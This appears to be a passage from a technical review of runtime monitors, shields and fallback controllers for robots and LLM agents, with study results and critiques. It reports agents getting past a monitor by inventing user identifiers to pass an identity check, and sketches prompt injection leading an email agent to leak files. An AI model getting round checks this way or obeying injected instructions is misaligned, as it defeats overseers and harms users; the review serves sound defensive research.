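1. The engineer lists the inputs that can change after each action. For the cruise control, these are the same four yes/no inputs as before.
2. She adds assumptions. Here, the driver never uses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. Read literally, these rules leave 10 of the 16 combinations of inputs.
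3. A translator turns the expression into an environment model for AJPF, the model checker for agent programs, which then checks the agent against it.
4. During operation, a monitor compares each event with the same expression and reports the first one that the expression does not permit.

The property was that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually either believe so again or be braking.

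| Environment model | States | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand, all input combinations | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| From a trace expression, all input combinations | 4,906 | 30 min 37 s |
| From a trace expression, with both assumptions | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The first two models have the same number of states, which suggests that the translation works as intended. The assumptions then reduced the number of states by about two thirds and the time by almost three quarters.

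Assumptions can also hide a fault. Ferrando and colleagues changed the program so that the car always obeyed the accelerator, even in unsafe conditions. AJPF still verified the property under the two assumptions. Without them the property is false, because a driver who keeps accelerating prevents the car from ever braking. In a simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions could make the car crash. The monitor reported the violation when the unsafe acceleration occurred, but reporting a violation doesn't stop the car.

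If such a report comes during testing, the engineer can widen the assumption and repeat the check, which in this case would fail and expose the fault. After deployment, the report has to trigger a handover to a person or a fallback. The monitor does not distinguish dangerous violations from harmless ones. Pressing both pedals, for example, violates an assumption but might be harmless. Ferrando and colleagues had also not yet proved that the generated environment models always match their trace expressions.

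### Switching to a fallback controller

In the **Simplex architecture**, an advanced controller without a safety proof normally controls the robot. A decision module monitors the robot's state and, when necessary, switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds a programming framework for robots on this design and adds a rule for returning control to the advanced controller.

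The decision module runs at intervals of length Δ. While the advanced controller is in charge, the module calculates every state the robot could reach within 2Δ under any commands. If one of these states lies outside the safe region, the fallback takes over. The module looks two intervals ahead because it will not run again for one interval, and the fallback may take up to another interval to act. The module returns control to the advanced controller once the robot is in a smaller region from which no commands could take it out of the safe region within 2Δ.

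The safe region must contain only states from which the fallback can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For A1, these are the states with enough room to stop. Suppose the interval Δ is 0.25 seconds and A1 cannot exceed 2 m/s. At that speed it can drive 1 metre in two intervals and then needs 2 metres to stop, so the fallback takes over when 3 metres or less are free.

After A1 has slowed to 1 m/s, the worst command would accelerate it to 1.5 m/s within two intervals. It would cover 0.625 metres while accelerating and then need 1.125 metres to stop, so the module can return control if more than 1.75 metres are free. If Δ were 1 second, the fallback would have to take over from a robot at full speed as soon as 6 metres were left.

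Desai and colleagues prove that, at all times, either the fallback is in charge and the robot is in the safe region, or the advanced controller is in charge and no command can take the robot out of the safe region within Δ. Every decision the module can make preserves this condition. The only fact the proof uses about the advanced controller is the range of commands it can give, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof. They do have to prove that the fallback is safe and that the module calculates correctly. The robot's estimates of its own state must also be accurate within known bounds, and both controllers must run on time.

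The test system was again a surveillance drone, with fixed and known obstacles and no wind. On one course, it took an average of 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, which could cause collisions, and 24 seconds with the fallback alone. With switching, it took 14 seconds.

In a longer test, the drone flew about 1,500 kilometres in 104 hours of simulation. On 109 occasions, the fallback took control and avoided a possible failure. The advanced controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In each case, the decision module had ordered the switch, but the operating system did not run the fallback soon enough.

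These crashes do not contradict the proof, because its timing condition was not met. If they are in addition to the 109 successful takeovers, as the wording suggests, almost a quarter of the switches came too late. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, could prevent such crashes, but they had not yet tested one.

### Blocking risky actions

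A **shield** checks individual actions and leaves the controller in charge. It uses a model to estimate the risk of each proposed action and blocks or replaces those that are too risky. A classical shield blocks every action that could make a bad state unavoidable, however small the probability. In a warehouse with unpredictable traffic, this might leave the robot with almost no permitted actions.

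Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues therefore allow some risk in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). One of their test cases is a fork-lift truck that learns by trial and error to collect packages among other trucks. They observe how the other trucks behave in small warehouses, then build a Markov decision process of all the trucks' positions. The model leaves out the packages, which affect the truck's reward but not its risk of collision. In a second test case, the arcade game Pac-Man, leaving out such details cut the model from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹² states.

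Before the truck starts, the model checker Storm calculates the risk of each action in each state. This is the lowest probability of a collision within the next ten steps if the truck takes that action. During operation the shield only has to look up the result. It blocks an action if

δ × (risk of the action) > (lowest risk available),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5 and the safest action has a risk of 2%, the truck may also choose actions with a risk of up to 4%. If some action has no risk at all, the shield blocks every action that has any.

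Over 300 training runs, the unshielded truck delivered all its packages without a collision 16% of the time. A shield at the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31%, and one at eight crossings raised it to 71%. Shielding more places made little difference. In the largest version of Pac-Man, with four pursuers, the player never won, with or without the shield. A ten-step lookahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded.

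### Why small risks can exceed the limit

A shield of this kind can approve every action and still allow a high total risk. Suppose A1 must keep its collision risk below 20% per trip. At each of two crossings, it can take a shortcut with a 10% risk or a detour with none. The last stretch always has a 10% risk. With one shortcut, the total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, but with both it is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which exceeds the limit.

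With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both short cuts. At each crossing it compares a risk of 19% with the lowest possible risk, 10%, because its calculation assumes that A1 will act as safely as possible afterwards. To keep the total risk below 20%, it would have to record whether A1 had already taken a short cut.

This example is adapted from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), which also proves that memory does not solve the whole problem. A coin toss sends A1 into the left or the right corridor. In each corridor, A1 can wait, which is safe, or drive on, which always ends in a crash. The probability of a crash may be at most 50%.

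A controller that drives on in only one corridor, left or right, meets the limit, but one that drives on in both always crashes. In a single run, the shield observes A1 in only one corridor, so it can't determine what the controller would have done in the other. A shield that allows driving on in both corridors fails to enforce the limit, while one that blocks it in either interferes with a controller that was safe enough. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a model in which no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some safe controller. When the limit is zero, a classical shield can enforce it without such interference.

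A shield must therefore assume something about the paths A1 did not take:

| Shield | Assumed behaviour on other paths | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The safest possible | Leaves every safe controller alone, but can let the total risk exceed the limit |
| Pessimistic | The riskiest possible | Enforces the limit, but in tests allowed only the actions a classical shield would |
| Extended during operation | The riskiest that the shield has already allowed | Enforces the limit and gradually allows more actions |

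Heck and colleagues extend a shield during operation. At first, it allows only the safest actions. After each run, it adds the choices proposed by the controller that keep the worst permitted behaviour within the limit. If A1 tries to drive on in the left corridor before trying to do so in the right, the shield blocks it once and allows it from the next run on. The shield must then always block driving on in the right corridor. Updating the shield during a run would be quicker but could break the limit.

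In the experiments, this shield was significantly more permissive than the other shields with a safety guarantee. However, it may need many recorded choices before it becomes permissive, and its guarantee depends on the model's probabilities.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents uncertain probabilities as ranges, as in the interval models described earlier. Its shield assumes the worst values in each range. It allows an action if A1 could then stay safe for a set number of steps with high enough probability. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe, so A1 always has an allowed action.

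### Dividing one requirement

An engineer can also divide the requirement itself. Della Monica and Francalanza, in *Pushing runtime verification to the limit*, propose rewriting a formula as two parts, one for a model checker and one for a monitor. Adapted to the warehouse, their example requires that A1 can leave its charger and reach a state in which it either can pick up a workpiece next or cannot enter P9 next. In their notation, this is

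⟨leave⟩(⟨pick⟩true ∨ [enter P9]false).

Here ⟨leave⟩ means that A1 can leave the charger and reach a state where the rest holds. The expression [enter P9]false means that entering P9 is impossible. The formula is equivalent to

⟨leave⟩⟨pick⟩true ∨ ⟨leave⟩[enter P9]false.

A monitor can confirm the part before the "or" as soon as A1 leaves the charger and picks up a workpiece. The other part needs a model checker, because A1 might have been able to enter P9 even if it didn't, so a monitor can never confirm it.

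When a requirement joins two parts with "or", either part is enough, so the engineer can choose which to check first. If she proves the second part before deployment, she needs no monitor. Where an error would be tolerable, she can instead monitor the first part in a pilot run and use the model checker only if the monitor does not confirm that part. When the parts are joined by "and", both must hold, so a violation of either means the requirement fails.

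Della Monica and Francalanza solved the problem only for a logic without recursion. Each formula in this logic covers only a fixed number of future steps, so the logic cannot express "A1 never enters P9". They did not evaluate the method on a real system.

Ahrendt and colleagues describe a more practical division in StaRVOOrS, a tool for Java programs. It combines rules about the order of events with rules about data, such as what a method must return. A static tool tries to prove the data rules from the source code, and even a partial proof reduces the monitor's work. They recommend statically proving whatever would slow down a monitor, and monitoring whatever is too hard to prove.

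Ahrendt and colleagues also suggest using an abstract model, like those described earlier, while the system is running to decide when the monitor can stop. If the model shows that no violation is possible any more, the monitor can stop. If it shows a possible violation, the monitor continues, because this may be a false alarm. A more detailed model allows the monitor to stop earlier but takes longer to analyse.

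### When the protection itself fails

One objection to all these designs is that the monitor may be faulty. The usual reply is that the monitor is much simpler than the controller it watches, so engineers can generate it automatically or prove it correct. *SOTER*'s compiler, for example, generates the decision module. But even a correct monitor can receive wrong data, since sensor errors affect it as well as the controller.

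Suppose the controller causes a dangerous situation on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor misses one such situation in 100. If their errors are independent, A1 has an accident on one trip in 100,000. If half of the dangerous situations come from errors in a distance sensor that both use, and the monitor misses all of those, the accident rate is about one trip in 2,000. A separate sensor for the monitor may therefore be more useful than a better proof of its code.

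The fallback may also be slow or unavailable. How much it reduces performance depends on the task. The drone's advanced controllers were in charge for over 96% of the long simulation, but on the short course, switching made the trip 40% longer. A shorter decision interval can reduce this performance loss by letting the robot get closer to obstacles before the fallback takes over, though control may then switch back and forth more often.

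A fallback is unavailable if it needs something that has just failed or run out, such as the brakes or processor time. The designer can treat "the fallback is ready" as one more assumption to monitor, for instance by testing the brakes at each station. If the test fails, A1 stays where it is. If the brakes fail on the way, the monitor may report it too late, so A1 needs another way to stop.

Monitors may require conflicting actions. Suppose A1 and A2 are both driving at 2 m/s, with A2 one metre behind. A2 needs 0.8 seconds to react and then 2 metres to brake, so it stops after 3.6 metres. A1 must therefore take at least 2.6 metres to stop, or A2 will hit it. If an obstacle appears 2.2 metres ahead, A1 can satisfy its front monitor by stopping within that distance or its rear monitor by taking at least 2.6 metres to stop, but it cannot satisfy both.

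A designer who gives one monitor priority is choosing which collision to accept. To prevent both collisions, the designer has to prove that a single fallback meets both requirements and make it take over earlier. With more than 2.6 metres free ahead, A1 could have braked gently enough for A2 to stop as well.

*SOTER* avoids direct contradictions by requiring that no two modules control the same output. Each module's guarantee then remains valid when the modules run together. However, one module's fallback may be safe only if another module also switches to its fallback. Desai and colleagues left this coordinated switching to future work.

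For their shield, Jansen and colleagues calculate the risk of a collision with each truck separately and then combine the results. If an action has a 2% risk with one truck and a 3% risk with another, the combined risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%. The shield compares this figure with those for the alternative actions and always allows at least the safest one. The calculation assumes that the trucks behave independently, which may be wrong near a crowded exit, where one truck's stop can force the next to swerve.

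## What changes when a learned model makes the decisions?

A learned model contains no rules like those an engineer wrote for the warehouse robots. A translator can read the robots' rules and work out every possible next state, so a model checker can examine the states in advance.

A neural policy is a neural network that selects actions. It calculates each action from numbers that describe the situation, using thousands to billions of learned weights. Anyone can run the network on one input and see which action it selects, but the network contains no explicit rule for when a robot may leave a station.

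A large language model (LLM) generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is a program that uses an LLM to choose actions, such as running a command or picking up an object. The model's input, called its context, contains the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and their results. If there are 50,000 different tokens, a context of 1,000 tokens can take 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. The context also grows with every action, so the agent never returns to exactly the same state, and a model checker cannot save work by skipping states it has already visited.

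Some tools prove limited properties of neural networks, for instance that small changes to an input don't change the output. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, notes that this problem is NP-hard, so all known methods can take exponential time, and considers exhaustive verification infeasible for modern language models. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, adds that suppliers keep updating these models. He proposes treating the model as an opaque component and monitoring its outputs.

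### Plans, abstractions and single actions

An engineer can still check an agent's written plan, a finite abstraction of its behaviour, or each action just before the agent carries it out. In an example from Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AgentSpec* (2025), someone asks a household robot to pour water onto a laptop. The robot plans five steps: find a mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour.

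A plan checker can test these steps against the rule "never pour liquid onto an electrical device" before the robot moves. The plan is one short sequence, so there is no state-space explosion. But the result covers only this plan, and if the mug is missing, the agent will write another. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while most deployed agents plan as they go.

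Someone also has to translate the task into a formal language. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the language model GPT-4o translated descriptions into a standard planning language. The output was well-formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. A checker may therefore confirm that a plan satisfies a requirement that differs from the intended one.

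A finite abstraction replaces the context with a few facts, such as whether the stove is on, and describes how those facts change as the agent works. It can cover many executions at once, but the choice of facts and the data behind them limit its accuracy.

Checking each action doesn't require predicting what the agent will do, so it works even for plans nobody foresaw. But a check on one action doesn't cover anything the agent does afterwards.

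### Rules for single actions

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the laptop example, the trigger is the action "pour". The check is whether the target is missing from a list of things that are allowed to get wet, and the enforcement stops the agent. Other rules require the user's permission, run a prepared action or prompt the language model to reconsider.

Wang and colleagues wrote AgentSpec rules by hand for three systems, using descriptions of the risks. Without the rules, a household robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. It carried out none with the rules, but its completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. In eight scenarios where driving software had broken traffic rules, the AgentSpec rules prevented every violation.

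The third system, an agent that writes and runs code, received 750 risky requests. Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught over 90% of the unsafe executions. In their detailed results, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent had not written the faulty code requested. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs with side-channel weaknesses, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through a program's running time. The researchers, acting as the user, let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because those programs were harmless.

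Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while an average run took about 10 seconds for the robot and 25 seconds for the code agent.

Writing rules takes expert work, so the researchers also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write them. On cases the model had not seen, its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. They prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, the paper reports that 95.56% of the cases the rules flagged were risky (precision), but that the rules flagged only 70.96% of the risky cases (recall). Elsewhere, the paper gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which contradicts the recall figure. One generated rule banned all pouring, including watering a plant, and another did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as dangerous.

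### Learning a Markov chain from an agent's runs

For some hazards, no single action is clearly wrong. A household agent may turn on the stove and may fetch a parcel from the porch, but it must not stay out of the kitchen for ten minutes while the stove is on. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a paper they revised in 2026, use this example to introduce a monitor that predicts such violations. It works in five steps:

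1. The engineer chooses yes/no predicates, here "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "at least ten minutes have passed". The answers together form an abstract state. With n predicates there are up to 2ⁿ states, which means 8 for these three and 1,024 for ten. The engineer can exclude impossible states and steps.
2. The agent performs tasks many times before deployment, and a program counts the steps between abstract states. In the example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 times. The estimated probability of that step is 31/184, or 16.85%.
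3. The program can add 1 to the count of every possible step, so that a step it has never observed doesn't get probability 0. This is called Laplace smoothing. If three steps were possible from that state, the estimate would become 32/187, or 17.1%, and a step that never occurred would get 1/187, or 0.5%.
4. During operation, the monitor finds the current abstract state and uses PRISM to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from there.
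5. If this probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes. For instance, it intervenes if the probability is 0.86 and θ is 0.9.

The monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to the language model's context. The warning names the safety rule, the current state and the risky step. Because the warning is only text, the model may still choose that step.

### Seven driving scenarios

Wang, Wei and colleagues first tested the method on Apollo, an open-source driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model. They recorded 30 simulated runs per scenario and learned a Markov chain from each set.

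Three of the four requirements were traffic rules with deadlines, such as stopping within 10 seconds of a yellow light. ProbGuard combines the chain with a countdown like the one in the earlier deadline monitor. A deadline of 100 steps requires a countdown with 103 states, so the combined model can have up to 103 times as many states as the chain alone.

The table shows how many seconds before a violation the warning came, on average. REDriver is an earlier driving monitor that measures how far values such as speed and distance are from breaking a rule. Its column gives the times for the setting that warned earliest.

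| Requirement | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop at a red light, scenario A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| Stop at a red light, scenario B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Stop at a red light, scenario C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| No collision, scenario A | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| No collision, scenario B | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
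| Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarm rate in safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% | Not given |

The warning came before the violation in every scenario. With θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, but the warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. Monitoring took about 0.1 seconds, so in practice the shortest warning would have come after the violation. Even a warning of 0.34 seconds leaves little time to react, since a car at 50 km/h covers almost 5 metres in that time.

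The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of θ = 0.7. At that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run, so the alarm didn't help distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones.

At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. Without REDriver's false alarm rate, it isn't clear which monitor is better. The test measured only warnings, so it doesn't show how many violations an intervention would have prevented.

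### Household tasks

The second test used a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. Wang, Wei and colleagues again recorded 30 runs per task and measured how often the agent did something unsafe and how often it completed its task.

| Intervention | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
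| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Add a warning, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed only 17.5% as many tasks. If no run counts as both unsafe and completed, about 87% of the stopped agent's runs ended harmlessly without finishing the task.

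The warnings did better than stopping the agent at θ = 0.5 on both measures. But they still left 14% of the runs unsafe, so they are unsuitable as the only protection where a single mistake could start a fire.

Calculating a probability with PRISM took an average of 430 milliseconds per decision. Because the chain doesn't change during operation, Wang, Wei and colleagues calculated the answers for all states in advance and stored them. The monitor then took 13 milliseconds with 8 states, 28 with 16 and less than 50 with 32. This time grew almost in proportion to the number of states, although they describe the lookup as constant-time. At that rate, 1,024 states would take well over a second.

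The tests don't show whether ProbGuard is safer than AgentSpec. Wang, Wei and colleagues report that ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens because it rejected risky runs early, but they give no unsafe rate for AgentSpec on the same tasks.

### How many runs does the guarantee need?

ProbGuard has a probably approximately correct (PAC) sampling guarantee. If the program collects enough runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − δ. Wang, Wei and colleagues calculated the number of runs needed for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, meaning an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

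The number depends on how strongly small errors in the estimated step probabilities affect the final answer. Suppose that at each step a car crashes with probability 0.00001, arrives safely with probability 0.00009 and otherwise stays in the same abstract state. It eventually crashes with probability 0.00001/0.0001, or 10%. If the crash probability per step is overestimated by 0.00001, at 0.00002, the answer becomes 0.00002/0.00011, or 18%.

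The conditioning number measures this effect, and the required number of observations grows with its square. For the household chains it was between 1 and 481, and the guarantee needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For the driving chains, in which the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, it was between 10 million and 100 million, which makes the smoothed version impractical. Wang, Wei and colleagues therefore used the observed frequencies without smoothing for the driving chains. This needs only 185 to 1,016 runs, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers only the property being monitored.

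The guarantee requires at least 185 runs, but all the experiments used 30, so it does not apply to their results. Wang, Wei and colleagues chose 30 to find out whether the monitor is useful with little data. Hoeffding's formula also gives 185 runs for this error and confidence. With 30 runs, it allows an error of about 25 percentage points, so an estimate of 0.86 is compatible with a true probability anywhere from 0.61 to 1.

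Having too few runs causes different problems with and without smoothing. Without it, any step that never occurred in the runs is treated as impossible, and 30 runs have a 21% chance of missing a fault that affects one run in 20. With smoothing, rarely visited states look more dangerous than they are. If the agent reached a state only twice, took the same step both times and could have taken three others, each of those three gets a probability of 1/6.

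### What the learned chain leaves out

Even with enough runs, the guarantee compares the learned chain only with a true Markov chain over the same abstract states. It therefore assumes that these states record everything that matters. In the stove example, they don't record exactly how long the agent has been out of the kitchen. After one minute, the stove is on, the agent is out and fewer than ten minutes have passed. All three are still true after nine minutes, so the monitor reports the same probability of staying safe, although the agent now has one minute to get back instead of nine.

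The engineer could add the predicate "at least five minutes have passed". But each new predicate can double the number of states, and the same data must cover them all. Thirty runs of 20 steps contain only 600 steps, while ten predicates allow 1,024 states.

The next state must also depend only on the current one, but a language model's decisions depend on its whole context. If the user said 20 steps ago that the stove could stay on, the agent may still act on that, even though no predicate records it. Warnings also change the context, so if the recorded runs contained none, the chain may no longer describe the agent after the first warning. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a poor abstraction can bias the estimates and that their guarantee doesn't cover this error.

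Deployment must also resemble the recorded runs. By default, the program gives every kind of input the same weight. Suppose the agent behaves unsafely in 2% of quiet evenings and 30% of evenings with interruptions. If half the recorded runs contain interruptions, the estimated risk is 16%. In a household where 90% of evenings have interruptions, the true risk is 27%. A new version of the language model could change both rates even if the household stayed the same.

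### Updating the model during operation

AgentGuard, a prototype by Koohestani, records each action an agent takes and its result, converts them into states that a developer has defined, and updates a Markov decision process after each step. The model checker Storm repeatedly checks the updated model, for instance to find the maximum probability of success or the minimum expected number of steps. This is similar to the runtime quantitative verification described earlier, but here the monitor must also learn the agent's own behaviour.

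Koohestani illustrates AgentGuard with RepairAgent, an LLM agent that fixes software faults. In the illustration, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. If the expected number of steps became very high, AgentGuard could stop an agent that was stuck in a loop. The paper shows that AgentGuard can be connected to such an agent, but reports no measurements of safety or accuracy.

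The maximum probability may also overestimate how often an agent will succeed. Suppose searching the code leads to a repair with probability 0.4, and looking for similar calls does so with probability 0.8. An agent that searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar calls the other 25% succeeds half the time. A Markov decision process leaves the choice open, so the maximum is 0.8, which this agent would reach only if it always looked for similar calls. A Markov chain that includes how often the agent makes each choice, as ProbGuard's does, would give 0.5.

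Continuously updating the model helps when behaviour changes gradually, but it does not predict the first occurrence of a new failure, because a probability estimated from frequencies alone is 0 until the step has happened once. Rechecking the whole model after each update also takes longer as the model grows, and Koohestani leaves faster methods to future work.

### Hostile inputs

An attacker can deliberately choose rare inputs. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Suppose an email agent forwards private files in one of 1,000 recorded runs because one email contained an unusual phrase, so the learned probability is 0.1%. An attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every message, and the probability for those messages may be close to 1. Recording more runs with ordinary emails would make the 0.1% estimate more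 precise, but it would not measure the risk under attack.

The engineer could leave the attacker's message unspecified in the model and calculate the worst case, but she would still need to know how the agent reacts to messages nobody has tried. She doesn't need to know this to enforce a rule that requires the user's permission before any file leaves the computer, provided the monitor intercepts every route by which a file can leave.

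A narrower rule that applies only to private files needs a detector to recognise them. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of private files. As with repeated sensor readings, the second catches nothing extra if both miss the same files.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and this bound holds however the errors are correlated. In the example, it is 5%, the same as for a single detector. The policies are written in Datalog, a language of logical facts and rules. On standard tests for agents that use a command line or other software tools, the researchers report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods achieved. The bound still depends on each detector's error rate. If an attacker disguises files so that each detector misses half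 of them, the true probability of a leak can reach 50%.

### What remains unproved

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found no system that guarantees the safety of an LLM agent's whole task. Static proofs need a finite workflow that is known in advance, while runtime monitors cannot check actions that the agent has not yet generated. They describe runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce safety, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

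Blocking an agent's unsafe actions may not be enough for it to complete its task. In one study in the survey, agents handled customer transactions under a monitor that blocked up to 94% of their unsafe actions, but in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one approach, the agents tried others, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an identity check. A rule about the order of actions doesn't catch this, because the identity check did come first, so the monitor also has to compare the identifier with a reliable record.

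Replacing a forbidden action may work better than blocking it. The survey describes Agent-C, which guides the language model towards a permitted tool call while the model is generating its answer. With GPT-5, this raised rule compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the task performance score from 66.1% to 70.6%. Agent-C can replace a single action, but none of the surveyed systems can replace a whole section of a plan with one that it has proved safe.

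There is also little evidence on attacks against the monitors. Dantas and colleagues found no systematic tests in which an attacker targets the whole chain from the written requirement to the intervention. The two surveyed studies that verify several agents together combine them into a single state machine, which doesn't represent what each agent knows or hides from the others.

The survey rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims. One of these, based on a single study, is that ProbGuard gives up to 15.84 seconds of warning without false alarms. With ProbGuard, the agent completed 47.74% of its household tasks. The survey gives the completion rate as 80.4%, but that figure is relative to the agent without a monitor. One reviewer selected the survey's 38 studies, and a later check found 11 relevant studies that were missing, including *AgentGuard*.
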